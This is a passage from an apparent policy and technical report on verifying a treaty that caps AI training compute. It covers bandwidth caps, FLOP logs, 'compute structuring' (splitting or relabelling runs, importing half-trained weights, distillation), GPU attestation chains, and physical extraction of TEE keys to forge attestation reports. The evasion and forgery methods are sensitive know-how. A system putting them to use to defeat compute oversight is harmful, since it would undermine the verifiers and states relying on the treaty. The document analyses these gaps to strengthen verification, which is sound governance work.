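Limiting memory would also help, because in the simplest form of DiLoCo each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the group's memory restricts how large the model can be. The draft treaty discussed earlier would require registration of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s but sets no limit on memory. Rahman proposes adding a threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. In the simulator, this cuts the largest model that an unregistered group could train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many groups to reach the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more.

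Rahman intends the threshold as a rule for registration, but a guarantee processor could also apply it by adding up the memory of the devices in the declared network graph. The memory threshold would also make a bandwidth cap more effective, because a developer whose model didn't fit in one pod would have to split it across several pods, which would then have to exchange intermediate results for every token. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that export controls could cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of accelerator memory, both of which affect how fast a single pod can train.

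FLOP logs can count operations across pods however rarely the pods communicate, which a cap can't do. If two pods exchange data once a month, each pod's log still adds the other's operations to its total. A log for 100,000 accelerators would take only 24 seconds to send at 1 Mb/s, so the slow connection between pods could easily carry it. The cap in turn limits how much data can enter without a log, for example from a server outside the treaty's control.

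Petrie and Aarne also suggest delaying outside data, and thought that even a few seconds might make it harder for separate workloads to work together secretly. Low-communication training makes that doubtful. If pods exchange data every ten minutes, a five-second delay takes up less than 1% of their time, and Rahman found that the ordinary delays of an internet connection had no significant effect. The delay would have to last hours to matter, which would make the pods useless for answering users.

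Petrie and Aarne would also record the total unexplained data, so that small amounts couldn't add up to a large one. In 30 days, a 1 Mb/s connection can deliver 324 gigabytes, enough for 40 of the compressed exchanges in the Llama example. But a pod that was constantly reading prompts would receive 220 gigabytes in the same time, so a quota could not be much stricter than the cap unless the host compressed the text.

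### What a cap would cost permitted users

The most obvious problem is loading a model, since copying Llama's weights into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The frequency matters because pods could also exchange gradients while the fast connection is open. At 6.2 seconds a step, a pod would train for almost 28,000 steps in 48 hours, far more than anyone in the cited experiments trained between exchanges. If the connection opened every hour, a pod would train for only about 580 steps between exchanges, which is close to what has worked for small models. It would be safer to open the fast connection for incoming data only, since loading a model doesn't require the pod to send anything large.

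The cap would probably have little effect on text services at first. But a pod would need an estimated 85 kilobytes a second, two-thirds of the cap, and Scher and Thiergart got that figure by scaling up a test on 16 GPUs to 128. They warn that larger pods may process more tokens per GPU, and that there is little public data on large inference clusters. If better software or newer accelerators made a pod 50% faster, it would reach the cap unless the operator compressed the text.

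Images and video are harder to accommodate. A pod of 128 H100s could send out only one 1-megabyte image every eight seconds, a tiny fraction of what it could generate. Scher and Thiergart suggest that most pods could handle only text, while a few with extra oversight handle larger files. If the parties set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, pods might accept images as input but answer only in text. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that blocking image and video services would be costly.

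A model has to fit in a pod's memory to run efficiently, and Llama 3.1 at 2 bytes a weight needs more memory than the eight H100s in a standard server have. A pod of 128 H100s has room for much larger models, but the parties might have to choose smaller pods if they wanted a low cap on training. Operators of the largest models would then have to run them less efficiently or ask for an exception.

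A bandwidth cap would place the heaviest burden on developers who train within the rules. One pod of 128 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, so it would need more than seven months for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which a treaty with a limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow. The developer would need a larger pod, and the verifier would need some other evidence about that pod, such as a FLOP log. A bandwidth cap is therefore best suited to accelerators that the host has reserved for inference.

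## Can a workload be rearranged so that every chip reports a pass?

A guarantee processor can check only the work it observes, but a treaty limits everything that went into a model. A host could exploit this by dividing or relabelling its work until every local check passes. AI governance researchers call this compute structuring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) compares it to money launderers splitting a large payment into smaller ones to avoid regulation.

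### One run presented as several

A developer could train a model to just under the cap, save the weights and declare the rest of the training as a new run. Both runs would pass with exact counts, as in the earlier BLOOM example. Petrie and Aarne warn that ordinary accounting, in which developers declare their accelerators and describe their tasks, might not detect this.

The proposed remedy is to attach the FLOP count to the data instead of the run. When a file of weights leaves a workload, the guarantee processor can issue a signed certificate containing the file's full FLOP log. A later run that loads the file inherits this log. If a run loads two files with some shared history, the log counts the shared work only once. The later run's verdict therefore also covers the earlier run, with little added burden on an honest host.

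But a host could load the weights without the certificate. Accelerators start from zero after a restart, so a half-trained model with no log would look like any other incoming data. The remedy therefore works only if the treaty also has a rule for data from outside.

Legal exemptions can create a similar gap. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American reporting rules count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on an estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute improves a language model's performance by about 2%. Under a treaty, that exemption would let a host train up to the cap and then add almost 15% more compute. A FLOP log needs no such exemption, because it can count small additions as easily as large ones.

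### Data from outside

When data arrive without a log, Petrie and Aarne's design records their hash and amount as a separate entry in the FLOP log. The entry stays with any model the data contribute to, and the host has to account for it.

One is an auditor's signed statement that humans produced the data with that hash. The auditor first inspects the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample. This takes skilled labour, and the auditor sees training data that the host may want to keep secret. The auditor may also be unable to tell whether humans produced the data. The European Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A treaty that copied this exemption would open another gap, since a host could exclude the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing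 them.

The other way is to enforce a delay. The auditor only has to confirm that it saw the hash a certain time ago, and nobody has to read the data. A dated entry in a public blockchain would work equally well. The host can still bring in a half-trained model, but only after the delay has passed.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a cap of 10^26 FLOP with a delay of three months. They say that a host would need ten restarts, and at least 30 months, to reach 10^27 FLOP. The count is slightly off, because ten runs of 10^26 have only nine gaps between them. The delays therefore add up to 27 months, and ten restarts would produce an eleventh run. The runs themselves also take time. In general,

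total time = n × t + (n − 1) × d

where n is the number of runs, t the length of each and d the delay. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would complete each run in 29 days. Ten runs would then take about 36 months, compared with nine and a half months without the delays.

Whether that is long enough depends on how fast AI is improving. A very long run eventually stops making sense, because a rival who starts later with better hardware and methods will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

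T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates T is about four and a half months. Two 29-day runs with a three-month delay between them would take almost five months, so even doubling the cap would barely be worthwhile. If a treaty slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, T would rise to 740 days, and a host could fit in six runs and reach six times the cap. A treaty that slows AI development more therefore needs a longer enforced delay.

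Delay also burdens honest developers, who would have to wait three months to train on fresh data or on another company's model unless an auditor cleared it. Interactive services can't wait at all, so Petrie and Aarne would admit small amounts of unexplained data immediately.

### Learning from an earlier model's output

That allowance is a problem when the incoming data are text written by another model. At 17 bits a token, ten billion tokens take up about 21 gigabytes, while the weights of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes. An allowance small enough to block a large model's weights could therefore still let in a great deal of its output. Delay also helps less here, because a dataset loses little of its value in three months and the host has to wait only once.

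If the earlier model ran on monitored accelerators, its log would accompany the text, and linking the verdicts would solve the problem. For models without a log, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators correct the compute count for the savings from reusing a model. They estimate that distillation and other forms of reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^26 and fail a cap of 10^26. They propose a similar correction when a developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting again (model expansion), which saves 20% to 76%.

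These corrections would be easy to add to a treaty policy, but the guarantee processor would need information showing that the developer had reused a model. The figures are also rough because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, they come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. A correction based on the largest plausible gain could cause a developer who gained little from distillation to fail.

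Reused weights raise the same issue. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer merges into a model or uses as a starting point towards that model's total. The parties to a treaty could agree on a compute figure for each openly published model and have the guarantee processor recognise the file by its hash. But changing a single weight would change the hash, and the processor would again treat the file as unexplained data.

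### Work spread over sites or providers

A host could also divide a run among several data centres so that each does a permitted amount. If every site has interlocks, the FLOP logs add up the work wherever it takes place. Without interlocks, someone has to combine records from the different sites. Heim and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward within one cloud company, which can see all its own data centres. It is much harder across several companies. The researchers propose a system for exchanging information while protecting customers' privacy, but warn that sharing details of training runs could expose commercial secrets and raise antitrust issues.

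Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, work out how such a system could detect a divided run. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers record each workload's hardware, duration, network speed and data traffic.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to each other or to a central body.
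- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The last assumption defines success as making evasion take three years or more, because frontier AI would have advanced by then. Seferis and Fist don't try to make evasion impossible.

One proposed method has two stages. First, a provider flags a workload as possible training if its total operations, its operations per second or the speed of the connections between its servers exceeds a threshold. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, the suggested flagging threshold is 10^24, to catch pieces of a larger run. The provider or a central body then adds together each customer's flagged workloads if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or rate of operations is too high, inspectors examine the workloads more closely.

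The rate limit prevents a customer from evading the rules with a sequence of small runs, because it applies however many runs the work is divided into. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that a frontier model would take three to four years to train. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at the per-chip rate assumed earlier.

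Low thresholds would flag large inference services all the time, since a thousand H100s reach 10^24 operations in 29 days. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few companies can afford frontier training that inspectors could check them all. They also argue that a host can't evade the thresholds by disguising a workload, because it can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. Rahman and Tajdari object that the scheme depends on each provider correctly classifying its own workloads. The thresholds make the first alarm less dependent on those classifications, but an inspector would still have to establish which of the flagged workloads were training.

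The argument is weaker for parallel work. Seferis and Fist point out that even if low-communication training cut traffic 1,000-fold, a frontier run would still exchange a lot of data at regular intervals. They also note that experiments with such training were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, though larger experiments have since weakened that point. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, the machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and developers could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. Rahman thinks that monitoring internet traffic favours the evader.

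Seferis and Fist note that their method would fail if training needed almost no communication between sites. For example, developers might train the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. So far this has worked only at a small scale. If it worked for frontier models, a three-month delay would offer little protection, because the host would combine the parts only once. Seferis and Fist suggest that hardware attestation might then become necessary.

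Their case rests on reasoning, without experiments, and assumes that cloud providers are honest. Under a treaty, the host may be a government that owns the providers or can give them orders, so it could supply false customer records or leave out a site. The verifier would need hardware at every site to take the readings, and another way to find undeclared sites. To find them, Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections. Registries are especially useful against scattered runs. These are less efficient than runs in a single data centre, so they need more chips and are harder to supply from the few that are unregistered.

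### Work that the rule does not count

Some methods of improving a model involve very little of what a rule might call training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can go into generating attempts at a task, which a classifier could correctly label as inference. If the treaty counted only the work of accelerators declared for training, most of the computation could go uncounted.

A FLOP log closes most of this gap because it doesn't depend on labels. If an inference accelerator's output reaches the model, its operation count is added to the model's total. But the log can also count unrelated work against an honest developer. If a thousand H100s ran inference for users for 29 days and then each generated a few examples for a training set, the log would add all 10^24 operations to the new model's total, unless the host had restarted the accelerators before generating the examples.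 The log can also miss discarded attempts. To cover these, a treaty could require hosts to declare the generation of examples as a single job and count all of it, but the verifier would then be relying on the host's declaration.

A cap on training also doesn't count computation done after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual at inference can often substitute for about 100 times more training computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26, but its training would still correctly receive a pass.

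They recommend that regulators consider inference when setting thresholds. It is hard to see how a treaty policy would do this. Total inference grows with the number of users, so a cap on the total would mainly restrict popular models. A cap on the computation for each answer would address the concern more directly, but the guarantee processor would have to recognise where one answer ended and the next began. A host could also divide a hard problem into many short questions, each under the cap.

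### Caps that lose their meaning

A host doesn't need to rearrange a workload if better methods bring a dangerous model under the cap. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a model that needed 10,000 H100s would need about 1,100 two years later. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems might take over some of the research and make that number fall even faster.

The true rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It derives this from the falling price of inference, after removing the effect of better hardware, and describes it as close to the rate for training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly by fitting a line to the training compute of successive models with similar estimated capabilities,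 sometimes as few as three.

The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Its last column uses 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit for unregistered clusters, running for a year at the rate assumed earlier.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after three years to match 10^26 today | Years until 16 H100s could match it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5.6 |
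| 6.75-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.2 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.5 |

These figures assume that an improvement helps small runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gain from some methods depends on scale, so a multiplier measured on large runs may not apply to small ones. If these methods help large runs more, small clusters would catch up more slowly than the table shows.

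The usual reply is that the parties can update the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the EU AI Act, whose threshold the European Commission can change without full parliamentary approval. Seferis and Fist make the same point about their detection method, which would need new numbers but not a redesign.

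The EU's experience shows that there can be pressure to raise a threshold. Ansari notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updates, and that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold applies to more models, so a regulator who wants to supervise only the frontier has reason to raise it. A treaty meant to prevent a dangerous capability would have to lower its cap instead. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processors would accept a new cap only if enough parties signed it, so a few states that benefited from the old one could block the change.

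The parties could avoid repeated negotiations by agreeing in advance that the cap will fall every year unless they vote to keep it. They could also define the cap by performance. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That definition doesn't go out of date, but a guarantee processor can't check it by counting operations.

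A lower cap also applies to more universities and companies and requires monitoring smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* concludes that governance based on compute would probably become infeasible eventually if progress continued, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### How far linked verdicts would help

If the FLOP log worked as designed, a host would gain nothing by dividing or relabelling work among monitored accelerators. The count would follow the data even if the host split a run into stages, moved it between declared sites or called part of it inference, though nobody has yet shown this on a real cluster.

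Delays, registries and inspections would make it harder to evade the treaty in two other ways, by bringing in half-trained weights from outside or by scattering a training run over small undeclared sites. How much harder depends on how long the delay is and what share of chips the registries cover.

Linking verdicts does little about text from a model that has no log or about extra computation at inference, and it does nothing about better training methods. A treaty could respond to those methods only by changing the rule.

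## How does a distant verifier know which device and software produced the verdict?

Suppose the host's ten thousand accelerators have finished their 29-day run and the verifier, in another country, receives a pass in the form of a short signed file. The verifier must work out from this file which machine signed it and which program that machine was running. Chip makers already sell attestation to cloud customers, who have a similar problem, so most of the chain described here exists in products. The last step, in which a guarantee processor signs a treaty verdict, is only a design.

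RFC 9334, an architecture document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2023, defines the roles in this process. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. A treaty partner that receives verdicts is the relying party. It could also check the evidence itself, but if it left that to someone else, such as the chip's manufacturer, it would have to trust them too. In two supporting roles, an endorser vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider lists the measurements that approved software should produce.

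### From the factory to the verdict

During manufacture, the chip maker burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the next steps on an Nvidia H100. A certificate identifies the device that holds the key, and a chain of five certificates in total links it to Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates.

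As the machine starts, each piece of trusted firmware checks and hashes the next before running it (measured boot). The H100 then combines a secret fused into the chip with the firmware measurements to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, so different firmware produces a different key.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD processors extend this to a confidential virtual machine, a complete software-defined computer inside a TEE. The processor loads the virtual machine one page of memory at a time and updates a running hash:

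new hash = SHA-384(previous hash, hash of the page's contents, address, type, permissions)

The final value depends on every measured byte and the loading order. It does not cover files the virtual machine opens later, unless the measured software checks those files.

The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine puts the nonce in a 64-byte field, which the hardware includes in the report it signs. A program that issued verdicts could use the same field to identify its signing key, by filling it with a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the public key. The signed report would then link the chip, the software, the nonce and the key, and the verifier could use that key to check the signature on any later verdict.

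Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values. Nvidia publishes signed lists of the correct hashes for each driver and firmware version. An H100 report has 64 measurement records, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. For a virtual machine, the software's developer has to calculate the expected hash. Others can confirm it only if compiling the same source code always produces an identical file, and even a timestamp can prevent that.

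| Link | What the verifier learns | What it must assume | What fails if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | One particular chip signed | No copy of the key exists outside the chip | A thief can sign as that chip from any computer |
| Maker's certificate | The key belongs to a genuine chip | The maker certifies only keys inside real chips | An ordinary program can pose as a chip |
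| Measured boot | Which software started | The first code in the chip measures correctly | Altered software appears under an approved hash |
| Fresh challenge | The chip signed after the challenge went out | The host could not predict the nonce | The host can reuse an old report |
| Signed report | The measurements, settings and nonce belong together | The signing hardware accepts no false measurements | The host can attach a good measurement to bad software |
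| Reference values | The software is an approved version | Someone competent examined that version | A flawed or backdoored version passes |
| Signature on the verdict | The approved program issued this pass | The program keeps its key secret and applies the rule correctly | The host can sign its own passes, or an error in the check becomes a signed result |

The assumption that device keys stay secret has already failed once. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used software alone to extract the root secret from an older generation of AMD processors, which let them forge attestation reports.

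A fresh nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the launch measurement may be weeks old. If the host exploited a flaw to take over the program on the tenth day of a run, a report from the twentieth day would still contain the approved hash.

AMD also offers cloud companies a signing key that hides which chip produced a report. Customers lose little, since they only need to know that some genuine AMD chip is running their software. A treaty would have to forbid this key, because the verifier needs to match each verdict to a registered device.

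### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

Nvidia's GPUs provide this protection only when paired with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so the verifier has to check evidence from two manufacturers.

On an Intel machine, the processor first produces a report that only the same machine can authenticate. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks this report and signs a version that outsiders can verify through Intel's certificates. The virtual machine also obtains a report from the GPU. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys that protect the data passing between them.

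The verifier needs to know that the two reports belong together, because otherwise the host could present a good report from one GPU and do the work on another. The measured software in the virtual machine has to link the reports by checking the GPU's report and including it in the evidence. The verifier therefore has to examine that software as carefully as the software that applies the treaty rule.

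Gu and colleagues found that the boundary between processor and GPU is hard for outsiders to assess. The H100 encrypts the contents of control commands but leaves much of their metadata readable, and a hostile host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing that metadata. The researchers also tried to read all 4.2 million fields in the GPU's control registers from outside. In protected mode, 1,042 still returned non-zero values, and Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do. They could not determine how well the system protects training data and programs on their way to the GPU, because that part of Nvidia's software is closed. A rival state would probably want to see the code, even though a cloud customer may be willing to trust Nvidia on what remains unknown.

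### How many GPUs can one report cover?

In 2026, the group of GPUs that can be protected together is still much smaller than a training cluster. NVIDIA's release notes for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, describe a mode with one GPU for each confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA announced a second mode that puts eight GPUs and four switches in one virtual machine and measures all of them, but leaves the NVLink connections unencrypted. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell systems support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

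VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. For existing 72-GPU Blackwell racks, the confidential-computing company Super Protocol (2026) lists a "bare metal" mode, announced in October, that requires customers to build and secure the host's operating system themselves.

Ten thousand GPUs in groups of eight would produce 1,250 separate sets of evidence. The GPUs' own encryption does not cover traffic between groups, so software would have to protect that traffic. The evidence would not show whether the groups had worked on the same model, so the verifier would need something like the FLOP log to establish that.

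### What the protection costs

The best public measurements for Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200s and Intel processors.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
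| Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Inference with standard software settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic hardly slows down. Most of the avoidable delay comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Developers can remove most of this delay by bundling the commands.

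Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, and encryption cuts the speed of those exchanges by 10% to 18%. If the same loss applied to the whole cluster, the 29-day run would take 32 to 33 days. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimates, developers would probably accept that much slowdown only with high-level political support.

The slowdown could be greater on a large cluster, since Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers or the time that attestation takes. They work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation tools, but comparing the same machine with and without protection is a sound method. Nvidia reports a similar figure for inference, up to 98% of normal speed.

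Protecting the workload can also make it harder to measure. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia disables detailed profiling and some precise timers in protected mode, because they could reveal what the GPU is working on. A guarantee processor would need this kind of information, so the manufacturer would have to give it a way to read the GPU that the host's own tools don't have.

### From "this program was loaded" to "this rule was met"

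Attestation can show that an approved training program started on a genuine H100, but not which data the program then read, how long it trained or which weights it produced, because these come after the launch measurement.

Property attestation tries to fill this gap. The measured program carries out the operation itself, hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and has the hardware sign the hashes. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a system for large language models on an Intel processor and one H100. It works as follows:

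1. Someone requests an operation, such as fine-tuning, and supplies a challenge and the inputs.
2. A program in the confidential virtual machine hashes the inputs as it loads them.
3. The program runs the operation on the processor and the GPU, then hashes the results.
4. It puts the name of the operation, the challenge and the hashes into its attestation data, along with the GPU's evidence.
5. Intel's hardware signs a report containing these data.
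6. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts.

The signed statement for a training run means roughly "this model came from applying this method to this dataset with these settings". The verifier sees only hashes of the model and data. It does not have to be online during the run, and several verifiers can check the same evidence.

Large datasets were an obstacle because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on a disk that the host controls, and training programs read them in random order. An ordinary running hash would change with the order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues used a multiset hash:

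H = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n)

The multiplication is modulo a large prime number, which keeps the result a fixed size. The order of the factors doesn't change the product. To stop the host from substituting one record for another, the program hashes each record together with its position in the dataset.

The added time depends on how much computation each record needs. Training took 5.9% longer with the data on disk, and fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion weights took at most about 2% longer. Evaluation took up to 12.6% longer. Preparing a dataset took 60% longer and calculating statistics about it 74% longer, but the developer would need to do both only once per dataset. Producing the attestation itself took about a second. These figures exclude the slowdown from running in protected mode.

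The researchers also used an automated proof tool to check that a host could not forge or replay the evidence. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody physically attacks it.

These experiments are tiny compared with the runs a treaty would cover. The training test used GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and took less than seven hours on one GPU. At the rate assumed earlier, that is about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^25 cap. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine in a distributed run could attest to its share of the data, since the hashes can be multiplied together. They leave to future work the harder problem of verifying the whole run when some machines may be corrupt.

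The properties they define do not include a cap on operations, but the method could probably support one. The program already has the model's architecture, data and training settings, so for a simple model it could calculate total operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens and attest that the result was below 10^25. For a model trained in stages, the verifier could link the statements by checking that each stage's output hash matches the next stage's input hash. The first statement would have to show that training started from random weights. Otherwise, the host could start with a model it had already trained elsewhere.

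### Tying the verdict to a place

None of this evidence shows where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that location matters because chip makers' security guarantees exclude active physical attacks, and that a standard attestation report can't show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in a workshop where its owner can open it.

Their remedy adds a second source of evidence, the trusted platform module (TPM). This is a small security chip in the server with its own key, which the data-centre operator certifies. The strongest version works in four steps:

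1. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the host's software.
2. The server creates an attestation key that works only while those hashes match an approved state.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the attestation key in its own report.
4. The verifier checks that both sets of evidence contain its nonce, refer to the same key and agree about the software.

Unless the virtual machine is linked to the TPM in the same server, a host could run the virtual machine in its workshop and forward the TPM's part of the challenge to an honest server in a data centre. Both signatures would be genuine. Comparing software hashes alone would not reveal the relay, because identical servers produce identical hashes, but the operator's certificate identifies the particular machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and formally proved that the method defeats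 this kind of relay.

The proof assumes that the cloud provider protects its buildings and would not attack its own servers, since being caught would ruin its reputation. That is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from Google, but under a treaty the host may own the data centre or be able to give its operator orders. The operator's certificate would then add little to the host's own assurance. Rezabek and colleagues mention that an outside body could certify privately owned hardware, using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. Treaty inspectors could do this when a server is installed, but the verifier would then depend on their seals between visits.

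Nvidia has developed a simpler check, which TRT World described before its release as optional software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their GPUs' health and inventory. It uses the chips' confidential-computing functions and estimates a GPU's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A host can add delay but can't remove it. The method might place a chip in a region but not in a particular building, and Rezabek and colleagues consider such methods inaccurate because network delays vary. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

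### Accounting for every chip

A true report from one machine gives the verifier no information about a second machine that never reports. To rule out missing machines, the verifier needs a list of every chip that should answer. It could then send each one a fresh challenge and check which ones fail to respond. Even a million AMD reports would take up only about a gigabyte, at about a kilobyte each. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public registry of attestation keys, which would also make it possible to detect a host that used one key for several machines.

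Undeclared chips would not appear in the registry, so the verifier would still need other ways to find them.

Reports can also leave gaps in time. The owner of an H100 can switch off its protected mode by changing a setting and resetting the GPU, so two good reports a week apart don't show what the chip did in between. Frequent challenges would shorten the gaps, but a chip built for a treaty should have a counter of the work it has done, which keeps its value through restarts and which the host can't turn off. The verifier could then check whether the verdicts cover all of that work.

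### Who would run the certificate services?

Chip makers run these services now. AMD and Intel issue the certificates for their processors. Nvidia certifies its GPUs, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. It also offers a service that checks the evidence, which Chantasantitam and colleagues used in their prototype. In RFC 9334's terms, Nvidia can be the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier at once.

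Under a treaty, whoever controlled the revocation service could make every verdict from a country's chips fail verification, and whoever controlled the reference values could approve a software version with a hidden flaw. A state that distrusted the manufacturer would have no independent way to check either decision.

AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware version, so each chip needs a new certificate after an update, and copying the certificates once would not be enough. The parties could require the manufacturer to deliver every new certificate to a treaty body, which would store copies and publish a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. The treaty body could also add its own certificate when inspectors install a chip.

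The two states could set all the reference values for the verdict software themselves. If its source code were open, each state could compile the program, check that its hash matched the other's and sign the result. AMD processors can already block a virtual machine from starting if its hash doesn't match the one in a signed file. If the machine does start, its attestation report identifies the key that signed the file. If the states controlled that key jointly, neither could approve a new version alone.

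The manufacturer's control over the chips' firmware is harder to remove. An outsider can confirm that a chip is running firmware that matches a published hash, but only the manufacturer knows what that firmware does, unless it lets auditors read the code and reproduce the file. Joint approval would also delay urgent repairs. If one state delayed its signature on a security update, the host would have to either keep running firmware with a known flaw or install the update and fail attestation. The treaty would need a deadline for approving updates and a rule about which verdicts count while an update awaits approval.

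## Could the host tamper with the hardware and forge a pass?

Every signature in an attestation report depends on a secret key that has to stay inside a chip. Under a treaty, the host owns the building where that chip sits, controls the power and cooling, decides who enters, and can take a server to a laboratory. Bank cards face a similar threat from thieves, who can study them at leisure but lack a state's budget.

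Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some devices physically. States have laboratories that can open a chip, read the signals inside it and alter its circuits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

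### What today's TEEs leave out

Chip makers designed commercial TEEs to keep out hostile software, not owners with physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers with such access recovered attestation keys from current server processors, which also undermined GPU attestation. Intel's October security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that the company's protections do not cover such physical attacks. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) calls the attacks cheap and notes that many cloud, finance and defence systems rely on these TEEs.

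A host that extracted the chip's key could forge a report that passed all the verifier's checks. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers key extraction relatively easy for a treaty host. A verdict that relies on today's products is therefore weak evidence that a state holding the machines has complied.

If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine processor, the host can use one stolen key to forge reports for any number of imaginary machines. But if it accepts only registered chips, the host needs a key from every machine whose work it wants to misreport. For ten thousand GPUs in groups of eight, that could mean extracting keys from 1,250 machines. If a team needed a day for each machine, ten teams would finish in about four months, which is well within a state's means.

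### Certifying who holds the machine

The industry's main response has been to prove that a machine is somewhere attackers can't reach it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that this is the realistic defence for now, because a lasting fix requires new processor hardware. In this scheme, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique ID. A verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the ID in the report matches the one in the certificate.

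With TEE Anchor, an attacker can't pass off a server at home as a bank's. Even a key stolen from the home server doesn't help, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's ID. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds just to get a signed report from the security modules (TPMs) that some earlier schemes rely on. TEE Anchor also supports AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai had to emulate the Arm hardware because none was available. Intel has a similar scheme, but it supports only Intel processors.

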